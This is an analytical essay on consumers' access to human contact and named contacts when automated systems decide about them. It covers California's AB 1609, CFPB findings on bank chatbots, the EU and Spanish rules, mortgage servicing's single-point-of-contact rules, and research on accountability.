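There is little British evidence on what firms do in practice. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), collects much of it. In a government survey of organisations that use AI, 84 per cent said they check its outputs, 67 per cent reported significant checking and 2 per cent reported no human oversight. Not all of these organisations use AI to make decisions about people.

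In finance, 75 per cent of firms reported using AI in 2024, and 55 per cent of their applications involved some automated decision-making. The assessment describes only 2 per cent of those as fully autonomous. The firms considered 62 per cent of them low in importance, but the rest include uses such as credit scoring that can affect customers badly.

These figures are less reassuring than they sound because the firms were describing themselves. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics" because a person takes part at some stage. The lender in the loan case could have ticked the box for checking outputs because its clerk was involved. According to the assessment, when a decision goes wrong, the costs often fall on the individual rather than the organisation.

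The ICO found something similar when it spoke to more than 30 employers for a report on automated recruitment, published on 31 March 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. The ICO thought many of them were probably making decisions with no meaningful human involvement, and Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean for AI* adds that employers did not realise this. An employer that thinks a person is deciding has no reason to offer rejected candidates a review.

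## The right to reach a person

A reviewer can't help an applicant who never gets past the chatbot. The woman who was refused a car loan had a receipt that disproved the debt in her file, but the lender gave her nowhere to send it and nobody to ask. New rules in California and the EU deal mostly with human contact, which means a person the consumer can reach, whether or not that person can change anything.

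Contact of this kind can be useful even without a review, because people often need to talk to someone before they know whether they want a review or what they want reviewed.

### Why people want to talk to someone

Customers rarely describe their problems in the company's terms. The applicant might say, "You've got me down for a sofa I paid off." She is disputing an entry in a credit file, but she may not know that such files exist. A good agent can identify the dispute by asking her what happened.

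Some problems don't fit any category the company has thought of. The CFPB's 2023 study *Chatbots in consumer finance* quotes a complaint from someone who had received a demand for a debt they did not owe. The company's online chat kept telling them to log in to an account they didn't have, a problem an employee could have recognized in a minute.

An agent with no power over lending can still tell the applicant who does. He can explain that the record of the furniture debt came from the credit bureau, that she should send the receipt there, and which department at the lender handles refusals. Otherwise she might spend weeks arguing with a company that can't correct the record.

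Software can often do these things too. A current language model would understand the remark about the sofa and could explain how to dispute the entry. The case for a human is stronger once the software has failed, because the customer can't tell whether the problem is her wording, a fault in the chatbot or the company's policy, and asking the same chatbot again is unlikely to help her find out.

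People may also want reassurance. The CFPB notes that customers with money problems are often anxious, and cites work by Michelle Shell and Ryan Buell of Harvard Business School on how access to human contact can reduce the harm anxiety does.

### The CFPB's study of bank chatbots

By 2023 all ten of the largest US commercial banks used chatbots. The CFPB reported an estimate that over 98 million people had used a bank's chatbot in 2022, and a forecast of 110.9 million for 2026. The forecast dates from December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared, so it is a poor guide to current use. The eight complaints the study quotes are also old, the latest from January 2023. They show some of the ways chatbots fail, but the study is weaker evidence of how often this happens because it gives no count of complaints about chatbots.

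Its most serious warning is that a chatbot may not recognise when a customer is exercising a legal right. Under federal law, a customer can report an electronic payment she didn't authorise without using any particular words, and her bank must then investigate, usually within ten business days. If the bank's chatbot opens a dispute only when a message contains the word "dispute", a customer who types "I never bought this" may just get a list of her recent purchases. Nobody at the bank would then be investigating the payment, even though she thinks she has reported it.

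The CFPB makes the same criticism of employees who have to follow a rigid script. In one complaint, an agent on a bank's chat service promised to open a dispute and credit the customer's account within 48 hours. The following week the customer found that nobody had opened the dispute. A second agent made the same promise, and 48 hours later the customer was explaining the problem to a third. It is unclear from the complaint whether these agents were people or software. The customer wanted "a person who can actually resolve the situation", so reaching a person without that ability would not have been enough.

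Current language models would recognise most such disputes. A bank would still have to give the model permission to open an investigation, and check that the model opened one.

The CFPB also doubts that competition will solve the problem. Customers usually discover how hard it is to reach a person only after they have opened an account and something has gone wrong. They can't choose their credit bureau, and often can't choose the company that collects their mortgage payments. In another complaint, a borrower had spent two weeks trying to reach a live person about a credit report that appeared to be wrongly frozen, and could not refinance a mortgage until someone fixed it.

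Banks have a financial reason to put up with such complaints. According to the study, chatbots save $8 billion a year, or about 70 cents per interaction, though its source is a 2017 Juniper Research forecast. Doctorow (2026), in *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots*, argues more harshly that companies broadly use AI for things they don't care about. That is too sweeping, since banks care about fraud and use AI to detect it. But a bank loses money directly when it misses a fraud, and may lose very little when a customer gives up on a complaint.

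### California's AB 1609

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026, as *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026) reports. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), a business of this size must:

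- tell customers that a chatbot isn't human, if a reasonable person would probably be misled
- let customers ask for a person in ordinary ways, such as typing a common command or choosing from a menu
- make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer to an agent within 15 minutes or to give her a specific appointment within one business day
- make a good-faith effort to keep any wait after that to 15 minutes, and all the waiting to an hour in total.

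The duty to connect customers to a person applies only during the company's regular business hours. A customer whose bank froze her account on Friday evening might have to wait until Monday to ask why.

The company can also choose whether to connect the customer to a person or make her an appointment. It could apparently book every caller in for the next day and never answer anyone within 15 minutes. An earlier version would have let the customer make this choice and decide whether to communicate by phone, text or email, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026).

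A company shows good faith by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance. A bank that plans its staffing sensibly but leaves people waiting 40 minutes one busy afternoon has probably not broken the law. The law also excuses failures caused by emergencies, power cuts and computer outages. Companies don't have to respond to emails, web forms or voicemail within 15 minutes.

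Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so customers can't sue under it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law doesn't specify whether each failure counts as a separate violation. If it does, a bank that failed 100 customers could owe up to $995,000.

A "customer service agent" is any natural person who provides customer service or technical help as the company's employee, contractor or representative. The agent doesn't have to be named or have the power to change a decision. If the applicant's lender is large enough, it could comply by having somebody in a call centre read out her score and apologise. She might reach a different person on her next call. This would help her more than the chatbot did only if the agent knew where to send her.

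A lender might also argue that the law does not cover a refused applicant. The law defines a customer's residence by her account address and a service as something she has paid or will pay for, but a refused applicant has no account and will never pay the lender anything. She could answer that the law expressly includes service to "prospective" customers. Business groups asked legislators to remove that word, but the legislators kept it.

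The law exempts credit bureaus altogether. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) and the committee papers show that legislators added this exemption in June. The applicant could therefore reach a person at the lender but might not reach one at the bureau, even though the bureau, not the lender, can correct her file. Federal law still lets her dispute the entry. Even so, the exemption is hard to reconcile with the CFPB's point about competition, because a consumer tired of waiting for a credit bureau can't move her file to another.

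### The objection about cost

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) led the main opposition, a coalition that included bankers, credit unions, insurers and debt collectors. In April, CalChamber (2026) warned of "massive costs". In its June letter, *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), it predicted that consumers would pay these costs but did not estimate their size.

The coalition's best argument, made in the CalChamber letter, is that companies might have to staff for peak demand all the time. Suppose a bank normally gets 60 requests for a person in an hour, and each call takes ten minutes. Ten agents can just keep up. If the bank's app fails and 240 people ask for a person within an hour, the bank would need 32 agents to keep everyone's wait under 15 minutes. Most of those agents would have little to do on an ordinary day.

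Appointments remove most of this difficulty. If the ten agents take 60 of the calls, the bank can book the other 180 for the next day. Those calls would take 30 hours, or about four extra people working one eight-hour shift. The coalition had asked for 48 hours to return calls, but the law allows only one business day, so a bank would still have to find those four people quickly.

Another of its objections is that a strict queue could delay the callers who most need help. If an agent has to answer a question about opening hours within 15 minutes, the victim of a fraud in progress may wait longer. Here too, the bank can give the caller asking about opening hours an appointment. Time limits might also lead managers to hurry agents off the phone. The law limits only how long customers wait, but shortening calls also shortens the queue, and it is cheaper than hiring more agents.

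The coalition also wanted the duty to apply only when a chatbot had failed to deal with the problem. Legislators were right not to accept this, because the company would have decided whether its own chatbot had failed. The chatbot in the loan case marked the applicant's complaint as closed.

Internet Works, a trade association, feared that offering a chatbot to even a few users would oblige a company to provide human support to everyone, including users of free services. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) quotes the association's view that companies would fall back on help pages and forums. The final law gives them little reason to do so, because it now covers large businesses whether or not they use chatbots and excludes services with a free option. That exclusion might create a different problem if a bank claims that it applies to its free current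 account.

The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) responded to a much stricter bill, which would have required companies to provide a human within five minutes and limited total hold time to ten. The think tank argued that companies use chatbots partly because demand fluctuates. It also pointed out that companies would not have to record how long customers waited, so prosecutors would have to rely on complaints. The final law doesn't require such records either, and it drops an earlier duty to run a process for complaints about not reaching a person. This makes the good-faith standard harder to enforce, because prosecutors must learn of delays before they can ask what the company did to prevent them.

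The Reason Foundation proposed judging companies by whether customers get their problems solved, by a person or by software. This is appealing because the applicant would rather deal with an assistant that read her receipt and approved the loan than with an agent who could only sympathise. But somebody would have to decide what counts as solved. A lender that counts closed complaints would record hers as a success even if her problem remained. A regulator could get a more accurate measure by asking a sample of customers a month later, but that wouldn't help a customer who is stuck today.

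Improvements in chatbots weaken the objection about cost as much as they support it. In July 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve official that AI could already do everything a customer support agent could, without making mistakes. OpenAI sells this technology, and its models did make mistakes in 2025. But the law costs the most for companies with bad chatbots, because more of their customers ask for a person. If chatbots come close to what Altman described, few customers will ask, and companies will need few agents to comply.

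Legislators made substantial concessions to the opponents. They raised the limit from five minutes to 15, added the good-faith standard, dropped a proposed requirement that online platforms offer a telephone line, and halved the maximum penalty for a first violation. The coalition had asked for $2,500 and a chance to correct the problem first. BSA, a software industry group, remained opposed in August, arguing that an employee who contacts a supplier through a shared support line could still count as a consumer.

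According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), the customer service software suppliers Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building transfers to a human into their AI products, and Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. The transfers therefore seem technically manageable, and most of the remaining cost is wages.

The Communications Workers of America, a union that sponsored the bill, had an interest in those wages. It told legislators that chatbots threatened its members' jobs as well as frustrating customers. Its account of the customers' problems may still be right, but a law written only for customers might have put less emphasis on how quickly a human answers and more on what the human can do.

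### What the surveys show

The California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote of customer service chatbots that "everybody hates them". The surveys cited by that committee, the Assembly committee and the CFPB mostly suggest that people dislike these chatbots, but several come from people with something to sell or promote.

| Survey | Finding | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2024 | 88 per cent prefer to talk to a human, and 35 per cent think chatbots solve their problems effectively | A research company that advises businesses on customer service |
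| Data for Progress | 70 per cent find automated phone systems frustrating, compared with live staff | A progressive polling and policy group |
| 594 consumers, 2024 | 81 per cent would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant at once | The company of the executive who wrote the article reporting it |
| Survey cited by the CFPB, 2022 | 78 per cent needed a human after a chatbot failed them | Unnamed in the CFPB's study, which took the figure from Forbes |

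The Ipsos figures are probably the most useful because they measure whether people like a chatbot separately from whether it helps them. Ipsos has a commercial interest in telling companies that customer service deserves more attention, but no particular reason to favour humans over software.

The headline figure from the survey of 594 people overstates support for a 15-minute limit. Most people who want a human want one sooner than California requires. Of those who would wait for a person, 16 per cent would wait 11 minutes or more, which is about 13 per cent of everyone asked.

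None of these findings shows whether people want a human or just want their problem solved. Someone who has spent an hour with a chatbot that can only repeat a list of common questions will naturally say she prefers people. A better test would give some customers a chatbot that can correct a mistake and others an employee who can't, then compare their satisfaction. The results might be unwelcome both to advocates of human contact and to companies that want to automate customer service, since those companies are often reluctant to let the software give refunds.

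### Human intervention before signing in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023) gives consumers the right to reach a person when they buy financial services at a distance, usually online. National governments had until 19 December 2025 to write it into law, according to the European Parliament, and the rules have applied since 19 June 2026.

The right to reach a person is mainly meant to make sure that people understand a contract before they agree to it. Under Article 16d, the provider must explain the contract free of charge and in a way that lets the consumer judge whether it suits her needs and finances (Better Regulation, *Article 16d Adequate explanations*, 2023). If the provider does this through a chatbot or an automated adviser, she can ask for a person instead. That person must use the same language as the information she received before signing, so a bank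 that sends its terms in Portuguese must offer someone who speaks Portuguese.

Before signing a contract, a consumer should always be able to reach a person during the provider's business hours. After signing, she has this right only "in justified cases" and if it doesn't place an undue burden on the provider. The European Union's examples are the renewal of a contract, major difficulties for the consumer and a need for further explanation of the terms. A customer who can't pay her rent because her bank has frozen her account could reasonably call that a major difficulty.

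The directive does little for the loan applicant, who understood the loan but was refused it. The EU's rules on consumer credit, mortgages, investments and insurance also have their own requirements about explanations, which take precedence. The new right therefore matters mainly for products that have no explanation rules of their own, such as some savings accounts.

The scope of a customer's right to reach a person may depend on how her country has worded its law. *Distance marketing reforms finalised*, by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, describes the right as one for consumers who are dissatisfied with an online tool. The directive's preamble does not include this condition for the period before signing. The difference would matter if an Irish bank made customers try its chatbot before letting them talk to anyone.

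Spain has gone further with a general customer service law, passed in December 2025. It bars large companies from relying on automated answering alone and sets a target of putting 95 per cent of callers who ask for a person through within three minutes. That is much shorter than California's 15-minute limit, but a company could meet the target and still leave one caller in 20 waiting far longer. California's limit applies to every request, although a company can plead good faith.

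## What a name adds

Spain's three-minute target and California's AB 1609 both let a company connect the applicant to a different person every time she calls. Daniel, her named contact, stayed with her case but could not change the decision, so she might reasonably wonder what she gained from knowing his name.

### Three benefits and three contacts

A named contact can give a consumer three things that other human contact may not: continuity, traceability and an addressee. Continuity means she tells her story once, and traceability means she can say who made her a promise. An addressee is someone she can demand reasons from and go back to if the reasons are poor.

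Suppose the lender could put the applicant in touch with one of three people. Daniel gives his name but has no authority. An agent on the lending desk can reopen a refusal but gives no name, and the applicant is unlikely to reach the same agent twice. Ruth can also reopen refusals, and she stays with each case until the end.

| Benefit | Daniel | The lending desk | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | He remembers the receipt, but the applicant has to explain it again to whoever decides | Depends on the last agent's notes | The applicant explains it once, to the person who decides |
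| Traceability | She can prove what he promised, but he can promise very little | The lender can trace the call, but she can't | She can hold Ruth to a promise that Ruth is able to keep |
| Addressee | He can only pass on other people's reasons | The agent can give reasons and act on them, until the call ends | Ruth gives reasons and has to hear the reply |

Continuity depends least on the name. An agent who reads good notes will know about the furniture debt, and software can now summarise every call. Ruth might remember something nobody wrote down, such as that the applicant needs the car by the 12th to start a new job. But a lender that only wanted to save customers from repeating themselves could mostly do so by keeping better notes.

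Traceability matters more to the customer than to the lender, because the lender can usually find out from its records who took a call. The customer can't, and "somebody told me in March" is easy to dismiss. In a dispute, a reference number would help the customer as much as a name. A name has more effect when the employee expects to hear from the customer again. If Ruth, the named contact, promises a decision by Friday and misses the date, she has to take the customer's call on Monday.

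The person an applicant replies to is harder to replace. If the applicant considers an answer seriously, as Duff requires, she may have a reply. Suppose the agent on the lending desk tells her that her income is too low even without the debt, and that evening she realises that the lender has left out her second job. The next agent can correct the figure but can also say that somebody else made the mistake. Ruth would have to defend the reason or withdraw it, because she gave it herself.

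If the applicant had to choose between Daniel and the lending desk, she should choose the desk. Her problem depends on one receipt, which an agent with authority could deal with in a single call. A named contact helps more in a case that lasts for months and involves many documents, such as a family's attempt to keep its home after missing mortgage payments. American law on single contacts developed mainly for cases like that.

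### Mortgage servicing after 2008

A mortgage servicer collects home loan payments and deals with the borrower, often on behalf of another company that owns the loan. After 2008, millions of Americans fell behind and asked their servicers for lower payments or another alternative to foreclosure, in which a lender takes and sells the borrower's home. Servicers were set up to process payments cheaply, and few had enough staff to negotiate. Borrowers explained their finances to one employee after another and got contradictory answers. According to Terms.law's *Your Servicer Must Assign ONE Contact Person*, a lawyer's guide for Californian homeowners, servicers routinely "lost" documents. Some borrowers lost their homes while another department was still considering their applications, a practice known as dual tracking.

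A lost document could delay a borrower by months. Suppose she sends her January payslips and tax return, and the servicer loses the return. By the time she resends it in April, the payslips are out of date and she has to replace them too. Each new employee sees an incomplete file and doesn't know it was ever complete.

In February 2012 the federal government and 49 states reached the National Mortgage Settlement with the five largest servicers. Its 304 standards included a duty to give borrowers who asked for help a single point of contact. California enacted its own foreclosure law that July, as LegiScan's *AB 278* (2012) records, with a similar duty in section 2923.7 of its Civil Code. The CFPB followed in 2013 with a federal rule on "continuity of contact".

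The table compares the California section with the federal rule. The California text comes from FindLaw and is current as of January 2026. The federal text comes from eCFR's *§ 1024.40 Continuity of contact* as it stood in June 2026, and the federal exemptions come from eCFR's *Subpart C—Mortgage Servicing*.

| | California Civil Code 2923.7 | Federal rule, 12 CFR 1024.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | Those who ask for an alternative to foreclosure, mostly on a home they live in | Those behind on the mortgage on their main home |
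| Exemptions | Banks and licensed lenders that foreclosed on 175 or fewer homes in the state in their last reporting year, and anyone servicing seven or fewer loans there | Include small servicers and reverse mortgages |
| Start | Promptly after the borrower asks | By the 45th day of delinquency |
| End | When the borrower has caught up or has no options left | When the borrower has made two payments in a row without a late charge under a permanent agreement |
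| The contact's job | Collect documents, say what is missing, know the status of the application, make sure the servicer considers every option, and have access to people who can stop a foreclosure | Explain the options, deadlines and status of the application, retrieve the borrower's documents, and pass them to whoever evaluates her |
| Team allowed | Yes, if every member can do the whole job and knows the borrower's situation | Yes, even if its members mainly do other work |
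| Enforcement | By the borrower, in court | Mainly by regulators |

Neither rule requires a contact with Ruth's authority. California's comes closer, because the contact must be able to reach someone who can stop a foreclosure, and the servicer must transfer the borrower to a supervisor if she asks. This is a useful middle ground between Daniel's authority and Ruth's. The federal rule requires less, but it would still have helped if the lender had followed it for car loans, because Daniel would have had to pass the receipt to whoever was deciding.

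The two rules also treat teams differently. CFPB's *Comment for 1024.40* lets the servicer choose one person or a team, and sets no limit on the team's size. A servicer might therefore call sixty agents in a call centre a team. In California, all sixty would have to know the borrower's situation. Neither rule expressly requires the servicer to tell the borrower anyone's name, though California requires a direct means of reaching the contact and the federal rule requires access by telephone.

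A Californian borrower can ask a court to halt a foreclosure sale until the servicer corrects a serious breach, or claim her losses after the sale. Terms.law advertises potential damages of $50,000 or more, but a court can award that minimum only if the breach was intentional or reckless, or resulted from wilful misconduct. Counsel Stack's *California § 2923.7* lists about twenty related cases between 2013 and 2025, so borrowers do go to court, though this doesn't show how often they win.

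The federal rule is harder for a borrower to use. It requires the servicer to have policies "reasonably designed" to provide a contact, so one unanswered call is not a breach. It also doesn't expressly allow borrowers to sue, as the neighbouring rule on applications for help does.

### Whether single contacts worked

The best evidence comes from Joseph Smith, whom the settlement appointed to monitor the servicers. In *Summary of Compliance*, Smith (2013) counted 59,586 complaints that elected officials sent to the servicers on behalf of borrowers between October 2012 and March 2013. Single points of contact were among the most common subjects. In 12,340 complaints, according to DSNews, the servicer had provided no contact, or the contact was hard to reach or difficult to deal with. In another 7,620, the contact was unresponsive. Together these are about a third of the total.

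Yet Bank of America, Chase and Citi had all passed the settlement's test on single points of contact in the second half of 2012. For each test, a review group inside the servicer examined a sample of loans, and outside firms working for Smith rechecked part of it. A servicer that failed had to correct the cause. If it failed the same test again soon afterwards, Smith and a committee of state and federal officials could ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million, or $5 million in some circumstances. Borrowers could complain to Smith's office, but they had no part in this process.

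The Office of Mortgage Settlement Oversight's *Compliance in Progress* (2014) acknowledges that the original tests had not adequately measured single points of contact. In *Oversight Update*, Smith (2013) describes a new test, which began in January 2014. It checked whether servicers told borrowers how to reach a replacement contact, and whether they evaluated their contacts and corrected poor performance.

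*Continued Oversight* (Office of Mortgage Settlement Oversight, 2014) reports that every servicer that took the new test passed. Those results did not include Ocwen, a large servicer that had taken over many of the loans. An Ocwen employee had alleged serious deficiencies in the company's internal review group, and Smith concluded that he could not rely on the group's work. *Original Servicers' Final Compliance Update* (Smith, 2016) reports that five servicers passed everything Smith tested in the third quarter of 2015, when their duties under the settlement's standards ended.

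The results show that servicers adopted the procedures, but not that more borrowers kept their homes, because the tests did not compare borrowers who had a contact with similar borrowers who had none. The complaints are also hard to interpret, because they came from people determined enough to involve an elected official, and only a borrower who has a contact can complain that the contact is unresponsive. Still, 7,620 such complaints in six months suggest that many servicers had assigned people who were too busy, or had too little power, to do the job.

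The federal rule remained in force in mid-2026, and the CFPB's July manual for examiners, *Mortgage Servicing* (2026), still covers continuity of contact. The rule's future is less certain. When the agency adopted it, CFPB's *Mortgage Servicing Rules Under the Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act (Regulation X)* classed it as "discretionary", meaning it went beyond what the statute explicitly required. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) reports that the agency's latest agenda still lists the rescission of discretionary servicing rules, but now as a long-term action, which may mean that support for rescinding them is weakening. The agenda also scheduled a final rule for August that would simplify how servicers handle requests for help.

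Enforcement of a rule could weaken even if its text stays the same. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026) describes an agency with limited staff that is reducing its supervision. Reduced supervision matters more when borrowers can't easily enforce the rule themselves.

### The contact line in a refusal notice

The applicant for a car loan gets much less than a borrower facing foreclosure. Regulation B requires some refusal notices to include a contact, but the contact can be an office, so "Credit Department" with an address and phone number would be enough. Once she asks for the reasons, the lender has 30 days to supply them.

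An applicant is most likely to need a contact after she reads the lender's reasons, because that is when she may learn that the lender is relying on a debt she has paid. Yet a lender that puts its reasons in the notice can leave out the line naming a contact, which makes sense if the contact's only purpose is to supply the reasons. Even when the notice includes the line, the person or office has to give her the reasons but does not have to consider her receipt.

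Lenders could improve on this cheaply by printing a direct phone number on every refusal, including those that already state the reasons, and having someone who can reopen an application answer the calls.

### What being answerable does to judgement

A name might also affect how well the person behind it decides. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments in which people expected to have to justify their judgements. They found that accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. It works best when people learn, before they have formed an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also:

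- care about accuracy
- be more interested in how they decided than in what they decided
- be reasonably well informed
- have a legitimate reason for asking.

Under other conditions, accountability may have no effect or make judgement worse. People who know what their audience thinks tend to shift towards that view, and those who have already committed themselves tend to focus on justifying what they did. Lerner and Tetlock also distinguish being identifiable from having to give reasons. Ruth's signature on a letter makes her identifiable, but she may never have to explain anything.

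Ruth's situation meets some of these conditions. The applicant has a legitimate reason to ask, and she is well informed about the furniture debt. But Ruth knows what the applicant hopes to hear. If she refused the loan herself, she may defend the refusal too stubbornly, and if she is reviewing a colleague's refusal, she may approve the loan to avoid an unpleasant phone call. The lender could reduce both risks by telling Ruth, before she opens any files, that she may have to explain her reasoning to a colleague who checks a random sample and gives no hint of which outcome they prefer.

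Later experiments give some support to making reviewers answerable. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) that people working with an automated aid showed less automation bias when they were accountable for accuracy or overall performance. This is encouraging for a lender whose reviewers accept the software's output too readily, though a laboratory task is much shorter than a week of reviewing loan files.

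Another experiment complicates the advice to judge people by how they decide. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Those who answered for the accuracy of their predictions did better than those who answered for their reasoning, although answering for reasoning made people better at sharing useful knowledge. A lender would find it harder to hold loan reviewers accountable for their results because, unlike forecasters, they seldom find out whether they were right to uphold a refusal.

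These studies examined accountability in general and did not test whether telling a customer an employee's name improves the employee's decisions. Their evidence suggests that the name would matter less than when the employee expects to have to explain herself, and to whom.

### Harassment, turnover and cost

The benefits of a named contact don't depend on a surname, and there is a good reason not to publish one. Someone who has just lost a home may be angry enough to look up the person who signed the letters, and an employee with an unusual surname is easy to find online. "Ruth, extension 4417" can still remember the case, answer for a promise and hear a reply, and the lender knows who she is if the customer complains. A staff number would also work if it always led to the same person. If it led to whoever was on shift, it would help to trace a promise, but the customer would have no particular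 person to address and no one who had followed the case.

Staff also leave. If 30 per cent of a lender's contacts leave each year at a steady rate, about one in six customers with a single contact will lose that person during a six-month case. If each customer instead has a team of three, and people leave independently of one another, the chance that all three will leave during the case is about one in 230. The team still has to share what it knows, so California's requirement that every member know the borrower's situation is very important.

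The cost of a single contact comes mainly from waiting. Suppose each employee spends 80 per cent of the time on calls, which last 15 minutes on average, and customers ring at random. In a standard model of queues, a customer who will speak only to Ruth waits on average

15 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 minutes.

If any of three people can take the call, the average wait falls to about 16 minutes, and with ten people it is about 3. To achieve a 16-minute wait with single contacts, the lender would need over 50 per cent more staff, so that each contact was busy only about half the time. Ruth could call people back instead, since many questions can wait until the afternoon. For urgent calls, the federal mortgage rule sensibly requires the servicer to be able to provide a prompt live response from someone if the assigned contact doesn't pick up.

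A small team therefore seems better than one person for most cases that need a named contact. The consumer loses some of the benefit of dealing with one person, because Ruth's colleague may have to defend a reason that Ruth gave. The lender can limit this problem by having one team member sign each decision and sending any objections to that person unless she is away.

### A name as a shield

A lender can also use a contact's name to protect itself. Daniel's letters every Friday may make the applicant feel looked after, so she waits when she should be complaining to a regulator. If she does lose patience, she will probably blame Daniel instead of the lender.

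The lender could give Daniel more authority, or at least the access to decision-makers that California requires. That would deal with errors in individual cases, but it would not help an applicant who objects to the lender's rule about furniture credit, because no sensible lender would let each contact rewrite its lending policy.

For that kind of complaint, a named executive behind the contact would be more useful. Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, such an executive answers to the regulator but not to customers. A lender could also print the name of its head of consumer lending on every refusal, with an address for objections to the lending rules. The executive's staff could group the objections, and she could publish a reply to the common ones every few months. A senior manager is also better paid than Daniel to take public criticism, and her name is often public already.

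The arrangement could still become a formality if her staff sent everyone the same letter. To guard against this, the lender could publish how many objections it received to each rule and which rules it changed. Daniel could then tell the applicant truthfully that he didn't make the rule about furniture credit, and give her the name of the person who can change it.
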